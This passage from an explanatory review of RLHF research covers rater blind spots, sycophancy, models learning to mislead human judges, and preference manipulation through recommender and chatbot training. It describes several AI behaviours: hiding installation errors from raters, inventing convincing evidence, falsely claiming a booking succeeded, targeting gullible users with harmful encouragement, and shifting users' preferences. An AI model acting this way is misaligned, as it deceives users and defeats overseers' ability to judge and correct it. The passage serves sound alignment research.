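In those shopping tasks, the simulated user knew whether she had got the right product. In a second set of tasks, about customer service, the simulated customer could see only the conversation, not whether the agent had done what she asked. The judge read her reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were still failures that she had thanked the agent for. Across 97 of the shopping lives, the larger the share of failures among the lessons, the worse the model ended up (a rank correlation of −0.81). Lessons that covered some skills much more than others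 also seemed to narrow what the model could do. The users were simulated and the models very small, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial assistants. The customer-service result probably applies more widely, because users' reactions can't reflect information they don't have.

### How much of the feedback is still human

Much of the feedback in recent training research comes from programs or models instead of human raters. Programs compare maths answers with known solutions or run code against tests. Reward models fitted to earlier human comparisons judge answers, and language models score or rewrite them.

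Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model on both maths problems, scored by automatic checks, and everyday requests, scored by a reward model. Its average results were better than when they used only one kind of reward. In their experiments, and in those of Jin and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues, no person judged the policy's answers during training. People had contributed earlier, by solving the maths problems, labelling the data behind the reward models or writing the messages in the logs.

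These are research systems, so they don't show the proportions used in commercial training. OpenAI's 2025 list of reward signals includes user ratings, correctness and safety but gives no weights. Cursor's products learn directly from users, though Composer is still trained mainly in simulated coding environments. The evidence shows that developers mix human, automatic and AI-written signals, but not how much human feedback is still used to train leading models in 2026.

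The two substitutes raise different problems for the idea of partnership. An automatic check is a hand-written reward function. Flattery and fatigue do not affect it, and for a maths problem it measures most of what people want. But it gives no weight to anything it does not measure, just as the reward for tidied toys gave no weight to the vase. Tests for code, for instance, may not check whether a colleague can read it.

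A reward model reflects people's judgements as they were when labelling ended. If the tidying robot trains against a reward model, its owner has a say in its goal only if her new comparisons keep updating that model or she can reject the resulting policy.

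## What human raters can and cannot judge

Raters can judge only what they see and understand. OpenAI's 2017 post on learning from human preferences describes a simulated robot that had to grasp an object while raters watched through a camera. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle, and the raters approved. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so raters could judge depth.

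More comparisons would not have helped here, because the raters themselves were wrong and new labels would have repeated their mistake. Fresh labels reduce over-optimisation only if raters can recognise bad behaviour. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is what people want, such as a correct answer, and establishing it may take several experts with unlimited time. The human reward is the approval of one rater in a hurry. The training reward is the reward model's prediction of that approval. Online feedback brings the training reward closer to the human reward, but both can remain far from the true reward.

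### When hiding an error pays

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF teaches when raters see only part of what happened. After some behaviour s, the rater sees an observation O(s), forms a belief about what took place, and values it at

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

where the sum runs over everything that might have happened, G(s′) is the true total reward of s′, and B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability she gives it. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it credits this value to what the system actually did. With unlimited comparisons, it favours the policy whose behaviour looks best on average.

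In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages from the CUDA installation. Working drivers add 1 to the reward, and working CUDA adds another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a little more, say 1, because the rater would mind. If the log shows that the drivers work but doesn't mention CUDA, she can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install CUDA or tried and hid the failure. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely.

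| What happened | What the log contains | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Both confirmations | 11 | 11 |
| Assistant stopped after the drivers | Drivers confirmed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error reported | Drivers confirmed, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers confirmed | −5 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. The hidden failure is the worst of the four outcomes, yet the rater values it two points above the honest failure. By the Bradley–Terry formula, she prefers the hidden failure with a probability of 0.88, which would fall to 0.27 if she could see everything.

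If the installation works half the time, an assistant that reports errors gets an average reward of 3.5, and the rater's estimate is also 3.5. An assistant that suppresses errors gets a true average of 3.0, but the rater estimates 4.5, so RLHF teaches it to suppress them. For reporting errors to score higher, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that the installation had failed when the log showed no error. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated rater, varying how suspicious she was and how much she minded hidden errors, and the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

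A suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the assistant should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1. A rater who is 90% sure that silence about CUDA means a hidden failure values the resulting log at −4.4. She values an open attempt at −2.5 on average, even though it will probably fail, so RLHF teaches the assistant to make the attempt to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. In a second example, the default settings leave no message when a Python library installs successfully. The assistant learns to skip the installation and still get credit for it if the rater is trusting, but to produce long logs that she would rather not read if she is distrustful.

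They also prove a general result for cases where the same events always produce the same observations. Compare a policy that RLHF considers best, but is not, with a truly best policy that RLHF would reject. The policy that RLHF prefers must show at least one of two faults:

- *Deceptive inflation*: it looks better than the truly best policy, and the rater overestimates it by more.
- Overjustification: the rater underestimates it by less, but it is truly worth less.

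Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, but it does not predict how often or how badly real systems will go wrong, since the simulated rater has exact beliefs and makes only random errors. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions optimistic and expect real raters to do no better.

### Agreement as a way to win approval

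A rater can see the whole of an answer and still reward the wrong one, because she does not know the truth or because she likes being agreed with. Researchers call a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways *sycophancy*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in four ways:

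- A user asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem. The assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like it and more negative if the user claimed not to.
- A user replied to a correct answer by doubting it and asking whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- A user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the most affected and GPT-4 the least.
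- A user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often went along with it, although they could name the right poet when asked.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected for Anthropic's assistant. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from the labels. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. But truthfulness also helped a reply, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The raters' preference for agreement was therefore modest, though training can amplify it.

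A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers generated 4,096 replies that agreed with the user and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred these replies to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that also explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the reply that agreed with the user 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else, so their mistakes came from being unable to tell which reply was true, rather than from vanity.

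The effect of training on sycophancy was mixed. As Claude 2 trained against that reward model, it became more likely to tailor its comments to users' tastes and to repeat their mistakes about poets, but it was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. In a separate test, using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy. Raters' preferences are therefore one of several causes of sycophancy.

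In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (October 2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 saved versions of models from five families for one form of sycophancy, dropping an answer when a user objects. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely did this, while every version with further training did so to some extent. If the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The stages tested included supervised fine-tuning, which does not use comparisons, so training on preferences is probably not the only cause. The study tested only open models, so the leading commercial assistants of 2026 may behave differently.

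There is also dispute over what such tests measure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and points out that the research does not examine whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. Changing a correct answer is an error whether or not users see it as sycophantic, but a warm comment on a poem is harder to classify.

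### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. One task was to answer a question about a long story, choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program. They used small language models with about seven billion parameters and trained them in three ways:

- for the stories, with a reward model fitted to people's ratings of similar arguments;
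- for the stories again, with a reward model fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers;
- for the programs, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for raters, who tended to write a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the story. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. For 250 questions per task, both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct judgements.

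| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The raters spent as much time on the trained models' outputs and wrote slightly more tests for the programs, so they had not become lazier. The models' arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, their invented evidence more believable, and their programs harder to read. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

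Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that these results rest on a seriously flawed set-up. They found from the published code that neither reward model for the story task was given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. Since the model often couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could teach little except persuasion. On the programming task, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense programs.

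Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preferences using a newer model that could take in the whole story. They had it reason step by step and gave the reward model the story too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Missing information explains why the original model failed to improve, but perhaps not everything else about its behaviour. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation and that they had designed the experiment that way, although their paper does not mention this.

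The critics did not repeat the part with human raters or test the other two versions. Their findings still undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect, because a competent developer would show the reward model the story. The human results are still useful evidence about a judge with a restricted view, the case Lang and colleagues analyse. Optimising against such a judge produced answers that also fooled people who did have the story. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They point out that this has happened in a product trained on its users' feedback, as with the GPT-4o update, but argue that feedback from paid raters differs in important ways.

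*Machine Bullshit* (2025) estimates how much each of four misleading tactics worsened the decisions people made with an assistant's help in a marketplace. Before RLHF, unsupported claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements, did similar harm. After RLHF, paltering did more harm, while vague wording misled people less. Paltering is especially hard for raters to catch because checking each statement will not reveal it.

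### Faults that better practice can mend

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sort the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy. They call a problem *tractable* if better methods could address it within RLHF, and *fundamental* if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They say this distinction is soft.

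Casper and colleagues class most problems with the raters themselves as tractable. Developers may choose unrepresentative raters. For example, OpenAI reported that about half of its raters for one project were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34. Raters may have harmful opinions that models learn to pander to, and a malicious rater can plant a hidden trigger in the data. Raters paid per example have a reason to rush. Casper and colleagues also class partial observation as tractable, and the white lines around the robot hand support this view.

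Casper and colleagues class several other problems with feedback as fundamental. One is that people cannot judge very difficult work well, even with full information and plenty of time. They cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which raters had unlimited time to find errors in a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical ones. People can also be misled, so a policy can be rewarded for work that they approve of but that isn't good. Developers also have limited money for feedback, so they have to trade its quality against its cost.

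The install example shows how a tractable problem can become a fundamental one. A developer can easily stop an assistant from suppressing errors in a log of ten lines. If the log has a hundred thousand lines, the rater will miss the error even if it appears in full. Casper and colleagues note that limits on time and attention can have the same effect as a restricted view. Showing raters everything then costs more than most budgets allow, so developers face the trade-off between quality and cost that Casper and colleagues class as fundamental. Sycophancy is also partly tractable and partly fundamental. Developers can choose raters who care less about being agreed with, but Sharma's crowdworkers had no stake in the misconceptions and still could not always recognise the truth.

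### Modelling what the rater believes

RLHF goes wrong in these examples because it treats the rater's approval as approval of what happened, rather than of what she thinks happened. A rater who praises the robot hand for grasping an object it never grasped is mistaken about the hand, but her praise still shows that she wants the object grasped. A system given her belief as well as her praise could learn this preference.

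Lang and colleagues tested RLHF with and without a model of the rater's beliefs on four versions of their installation examples, using a simulated rater whose beliefs were known exactly. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. RLHF that accounted for the rater's beliefs chose the right policy in three, but the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback had not determined the answer.

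The remaining failure occurs because different values can fit the same feedback. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. If the rater thinks both cases equally likely, we can infer only their average value, 11, from her choices. A learner could equally infer that success is worth 20 with error messages off and 2 with them on, and it would then switch them off. No number of comparisons can rule this out. Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback does determine the values, small errors in the assumptions about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

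Nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of events, however. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in *features*, general properties that a piece of behaviour has to a greater or lesser degree. Its true value is

G(ξ) = Σ λ_ω(ξ) · R(ω),

where ξ is the behaviour, λ_ω(ξ) is how strongly it has feature ω, and R(ω) is how much the person likes that feature. When she gives feedback, she uses the strengths she believes are there in place of the true ones.

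Suppose the tidying robot's owner cares about toys in the box and minutes of noise. One afternoon she believes the robot put away five toys with ten minutes of noise, and she values this at 3. Another afternoon she believes it put away two toys with ten minutes of noise, and she values this at 0. A toy in the box must then be worth 1 to her and a minute of noise −0.2. If the robot really put one toy in the box on the first afternoon and pushed four under the sofa, the method gives its work a value of 1 − 2 = −1 instead of her 3.

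This corrects the credit for the toys in the box, but not for the ones under the sofa. If the owner never suspects that toys are there, none of her feedback shows how much she would mind them. Lang and Forré prove that the true value can be recovered when her beliefs, taken over everything she observes, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. The method also requires knowing which features matter to her, how strongly the robot's behaviour actually has each one, and what she believes in each case. They consider it unrealistic to specify all this exactly and suggest adapting a large pretrained model to approximate it. The proposal is theoretical, and they have not tested it on human raters.

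### Helping raters with other models

Another approach is to give the rater more information before she judges. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*. Developers train models with ordinary feedback on tasks that people can judge. These models then help people judge a harder task, and a model trained on that task can help them judge one that is harder still. For the installation, one helper might check that CUDA runs and another might look for commands that suppress errors.

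The proposal assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, and that each helper's job is easier than the task it helps to judge. It also requires that errors not build up from one level to the next. A helper trained on raters' approval may have learned to sound thorough without being thorough, which would make the rater more confident but no more accurate.

The install example shows roughly how good a helper has to be. Suppose it catches a hidden failure with probability q and never raises a false alarm. When it catches one, the rater values the result at −5. When it finds nothing, she still values the silent log at −2 if her suspicion stays at 50%. Hiding a failure then scores −5q − 2(1 − q) on average, which is below the −4 for honesty when q is above two thirds. But a rater who trusts the helper becomes less suspicious when it finds nothing. If she updates her belief by Bayes'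 rule, the helper has to catch more than 80% of hidden failures. Below that, hiding still scores higher than honesty, even though the rater is better informed.

Wen and colleagues list several ways researchers have tried to help raters: splitting a task into parts, generating tests, writing critiques and staging debates. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two language models argue for opposite answers about a story that the human judge could not read. Judges reached 88% accuracy, against 60% without help. They could rely on quotations that a program had checked against the story, and one debater always defended the right answer. A debate helps the judge much less if both models make the same mistake, or if the crucial evidence cannot be quoted.

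According to Wen and colleagues, most trials of assisted rating have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, though Saunders and colleagues' work on critiques is an exception. A helper that finds ordinary bugs may miss the ones that survive training because they are hard to find.

When Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before the conversation that the Claude 2 reward model was scoring, the model selected fewer sycophantic replies. It must therefore have had some information about truth that its usual scores did not reflect. With the request, it still fell far short of a perfect judge. On the hardest misconceptions, with a policy instructed to be sycophantic, a perfect judge choosing from 4,096 replies would have reduced sycophantic answers to about 25%, compared with about 75% for the ordinary reward model.

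### Asking raters for more than a choice

The developer learns very little from a comparison about why a rater preferred one answer. The rater could also state her confidence, mark the faulty sentence, explain her objection or correct the answer. Wen and colleagues asked their raters only whether an output was correct, and suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder to game.

Their own data give some reason for doubt. The raters recorded how confident they were, and after the model was trained, they marked more of its wrong arguments about stories as correct with 100% confidence. Discarding uncertain judgements would not have removed these errors. But the result comes from the disputed set-up, and the payment scheme discouraged raters from admitting they were unsure.

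More detailed feedback helps when the rater knows something that a simple choice leaves out. In the install example, she might write that the log should have mentioned CUDA, and the developer could then require a report on every step. But she can't describe an event that left no trace. If two different events produce the same log, her comments will be the same on average, however detailed they are. Her comments can still show what she believes happened, which is part of the information Lang and Forré's method needs.

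Lang and colleagues suggest that the rater could also question the assistant about what it did, to bring her closer to seeing everything. This assumes that the assistant will report what it knows in terms she can understand, and they point out that nobody has yet found a reliable way to ensure that it will. If developers trained those reports on her approval, a false but reassuring report could again be rated higher than an honest one.

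## Preferences that change, and machines that change them

A rater can see everything and still judge differently next year. Suppose the tidying robot's owner used to prefer clips in which it works slowly and quietly, and now prefers fast, noisy ones. Three different histories could produce the same comparisons:

- Her preference never changed. She always cared most about having the room finished by six, but her early comparisons showed afternoons with time to spare. The robot is only now learning this.
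- Her preference changed by itself. Since the baby began to crawl, noise bothers her less than toys on the floor.
- The robot changed it. It grew a little louder each week until she stopped minding.

The right response differs. In the first case the robot should learn from all her comparisons, and in the second it should let the old ones fade. In the third, following the new comparisons rewards the robot for altering its judge. (Someone who is still finding out her own taste, like the tea-or-coffee drinker in Chan's game, would produce similar data again.)

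The comparisons alone can't show which history is true. Detecting the robot's influence requires knowing how her preferences would have developed without it, which a randomised experiment can sometimes show. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites one in which people lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. The experiment measured the effect of the whole service, so it can't show how much of that effect came from the algorithm that ranks posts.

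Asking people for feedback can also change their answers. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. They also review evidence that people's answers depend on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. A robot that asks its owner to compare two clips may therefore help create the preference it records.

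### A reward function that can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP to cover all three histories. Their *dynamic-reward* model, or DR-MDP, has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states and A the set of the machine's actions, as before.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could reach. Each θ covers whatever affects her judgement, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
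- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of the person, given what the machine does.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for a step as the person would judge it in cognitive state θ.

In an assistance game, θ stays fixed and the machine can't see it. Carroll and colleagues let θ change, and assume that the machine knows every R_θ and how its actions shift the person from one θ to another. They make this generous assumption to show that a problem remains even without uncertainty. The same step can earn a different reward under each θ, so somebody has to decide which θ to score it by. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every θ.

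They define a machine as influencing a person if it makes any sequence of the person's cognitive states more or less likely than a policy that always does nothing would. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is best under it influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so it doesn't matter whether the machine represents the person's mind.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

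In the paper's main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The rewards are:

| Who judges | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he were to start believing them, but once he believes them, he always wants to see them, even if he were to recover.

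Suppose the system maximises reward as Bob judges it at each moment. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him the theories at every step earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing the theories earns 0, so the system leaves Bob alone. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so it converts him. It does the same over any longer period. Over 100 steps, doing nothing earns 1,000 and showing the theories earns 9,800.

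Anyone who defends this result because Bob ends up happier by his own account is assuming that a believer's 100 and a sceptic's −100 are on the same scale. This defence also invites tactical scoring, as Carroll and colleagues note. If natural Bob knew how the system added up the scores, he could rate conversion at −10,000 to prevent it, and believing Bob could raise his own score in reply, and so on without end.

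The obvious fix is to use only Bob's initial preferences. A developer does roughly this by fitting a reward model once and then training a system against it over long interactions. If Bob is a sceptic when he gives his feedback, the system never shows him a conspiracy theory, but if he is already a believer, it shows him one at every step. If he happens to recover, the system converts him again, because it still scores his recovery by the preferences he had as a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Fitting a new reward model every month wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system keeps Bob a believer, he will keep asking for conspiracy theories.

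Acting on a person's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that the person will keep them. In a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that acts on his initial preferences encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him after he has become an unhappy poet, even though he now rates this at a reward of −10 per step.

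### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows the best policy under each objective for Bob, who starts as a sceptic; for Derek; and for a news reader who enjoys clickbait at first but then becomes disillusioned. Where several policies tie, the table gives the least desirable one.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | News reader |
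|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows real news until the last step, then clickbait |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the machine doesn't influence her | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows real news |
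| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Shows real news |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the machine | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait |
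| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows real news |

**The person at each moment.** Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences the person has then, so the machine can earn more by changing her into someone easier to please. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to optimising this objective, and Carroll and colleagues also place TAMER here. Myopic reward gives the machine no credit for later approval, which protects Bob while he is sceptical. Once he believes conspiracy theories, though, the system keeps showing them to him. It also chooses clickbait, because the reader's disillusionment comes later. The constrained version allows only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been without the system. That rules out manipulation, but also teaching and therapy, and in most of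 the examples the only policy allowed is to do nothing.

Initial reward and final reward each use the preferences of one self to judge the whole period. Initial reward has the faults described above. Final reward assumes that people judge best in hindsight, which is true only if the machine did not shape that hindsight. Under final reward, converting Bob scores higher than inaction even when there is just one step, because the converted Bob scores that step at 100 and the sceptic would have scored inaction at 10. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF for language models resembles final reward, since raters compare answers after reading them and an answer can persuade the rater to approve of it. With single replies, RLHF also resembles myopic reward. They stress that all these comparisons depend on simplifications.

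Privileged reward lets the designer choose which preferences to judge by, for instance those the person would have with better information and more time to think. If that choice is good, the objective is sound. But nobody can put a person into that ideal state and ask her, so the designer ends up deciding for her what she would want.

Natural-shifts reward uses the preferences a person would have had without the machine. This lets preferences develop, which avoids some lock-in, but it rules out any improvement that the machine could bring about. It can still lead the machine to influence people, as it does with Derek, who would long to be a poet without the machine.

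ParetoUD first keeps only the policies that every reachable self judges at least as good as doing nothing. From these it picks one where no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. The drawback is that a single dissenting self can veto an action, and natural Bob and believing Bob don't agree on any action.

The second step of ParetoUD excludes inaction whenever another option is better for every self, so Kanwal and Tran go too far when they object that inaction always satisfies it. The paper includes such a case, which points to a different weakness. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but aims for two, and he scores this life at −1 a day. The machine can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD allows this because every self agrees that drinking two units is better than drinking one. Yet anxious Charlie scores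 his new life at −5 a day. ParetoUD misses this loss because each self compares the outcomes by its own standard, and none of these comparisons includes the harm of changing from one self to another.

Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula based only on the structure of the problem can succeed where these eight fail. In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has energy. The example has exactly the same payoffs as Bob's, with tired Diana in place of the sceptic. Every objective that makes the machine nudge Diana therefore also makes it convert Bob. Many people would want the machine to treat the two cases differently, but the difference lies in facts about conspiracy theories and exercise that the rewards don't contain.

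One could reply that the rewards are incomplete, and that Bob's should include how much he minds being manipulated. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle, but they doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant from people. They also note that their own model gives people no way to say directly which changes in themselves they would accept.

### Training on ratings from users who can be manipulated

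These examples show what the best policy would be, but actual training may never find it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether it does. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with users played by other language models, which gave thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings. They used four kinds of conversation, with 28 variations and about 128,000 opening situations.

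| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it, because she then had a good experience | Leave out the risks and nudge her towards it |
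| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Models from a second family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Only some of this involves changing what people want. In the therapy and political conversations, the model exploits wishes and opinions the user already has, and in the false booking it hides a fact, much like the suppressed error message in the CUDA example. The closest match to Bob's case is the model that persuades an undecided user to smoke, or asks a traveller whether she really wants to go to New York in this weather. All four happen because the rating can rise without the user being any better served.

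At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy conversations, so they divided those users into two groups. Users in the first group had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers found that the exact clue didn't matter, and the model learned to do this even when the backgrounds did not describe anyone as gullible.

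Such targeting may raise the average reward only slightly. Suppose 98% of users give +1 for sound advice and −1 for the other kind of reply, and the remaining 2% do the reverse. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.96, and one that gives each user the kind of reply they reward averages 1. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general.

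Two safeguards did not solve the problem:

- **More safety training.** The researchers mixed standard safety data into every round. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it didn't reduce the harm by much.
- **Filtering.** A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, looked for harmful conversations and removed them from the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about the booking, and the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

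This second result is especially relevant to changing preferences, because a filter that can detect a false statement may miss a doubtful remark about the weather, which looks like ordinary conversation.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful models. With 2% of users open to manipulation, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's. Extra safety training improved the scores, but the harm in the therapy conversations continued, so a developer relying on the tests would have been falsely reassured. Asking a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying didn't help either, because the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

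No real person took part in the study, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm. They call the set-up for the smoking advice unrealistic. The experiments therefore don't measure how many real users would give such ratings. They do show that if such users exist, ordinary training produces a model that finds and exploits them, even if nobody intends it. OpenAI partly blamed thumbs-up data for the problems with its GPT-4o update, which suggests that some real ratings reward flattery.

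### Giving recent labels more weight

When preferences drift by themselves, the simplest answer is to trust new comparisons more than old ones. The 2017 Atari system did this crudely by discarding the oldest. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, give each comparison in direct preference optimisation the weight

γ^(T − t − 1),

where t is the time of the comparison, T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95 and one step per week, a comparison loses half its weight in about three months, and a year-old one counts for about 7% of a new one. The owner's old comparisons about noise would fade without anyone having to decide that they were out of date.

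To test the method, Son and colleagues simulated drift. In one dataset, opinions on global issues moved gradually from those of people in the US to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method predicted current opinions correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for the ordinary method. In another dataset, one reward model supplied the early labels and a different one supplied the later labels. The gap between the methods reached about 20 percentage points when most labels flipped shortly before the present. Without drift, the two methods did equally well. Telling the model the date of each comparison, instead of weighting the comparisons, made almost no difference.

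They also prove an upper bound on the error for a simplified class of policies, assuming a known limit on the total change in preferences. This bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, more slowly than the square root usual for fixed preferences.

Weighting comparisons by age is flawed because a comparison's age doesn't show why the preference changed. Once Bob has become a believer, his latest labels favor conspiracy theories, and the weighting makes the system follow them sooner. The weighting can also discount evidence that is still correct. The owner minds broken vases as much as ever, but if the robot hasn't come near one for a year, her comparisons about vases have lost most of their weight. Son and colleagues do not claim to deal with influence on preferences. They train a model once on stored data and release it unchanged. They compare their objective to privileged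 reward, with the present as the privileged time, and to initial reward, since later users meet a model that reflects past preferences.

### Planning over shorter periods

A machine that plans only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, because the benefits of converting him come later. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible selves and an irreversible change. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, by any margin, then real-time reward favours the change over a long enough period. The loss occurs once and the gain recurs, so a gain of 0.1 per step outweighs a loss of 100 after a thousand steps. A short horizon removes this incentive and also prevents the machine from using slow forms of influence during training.

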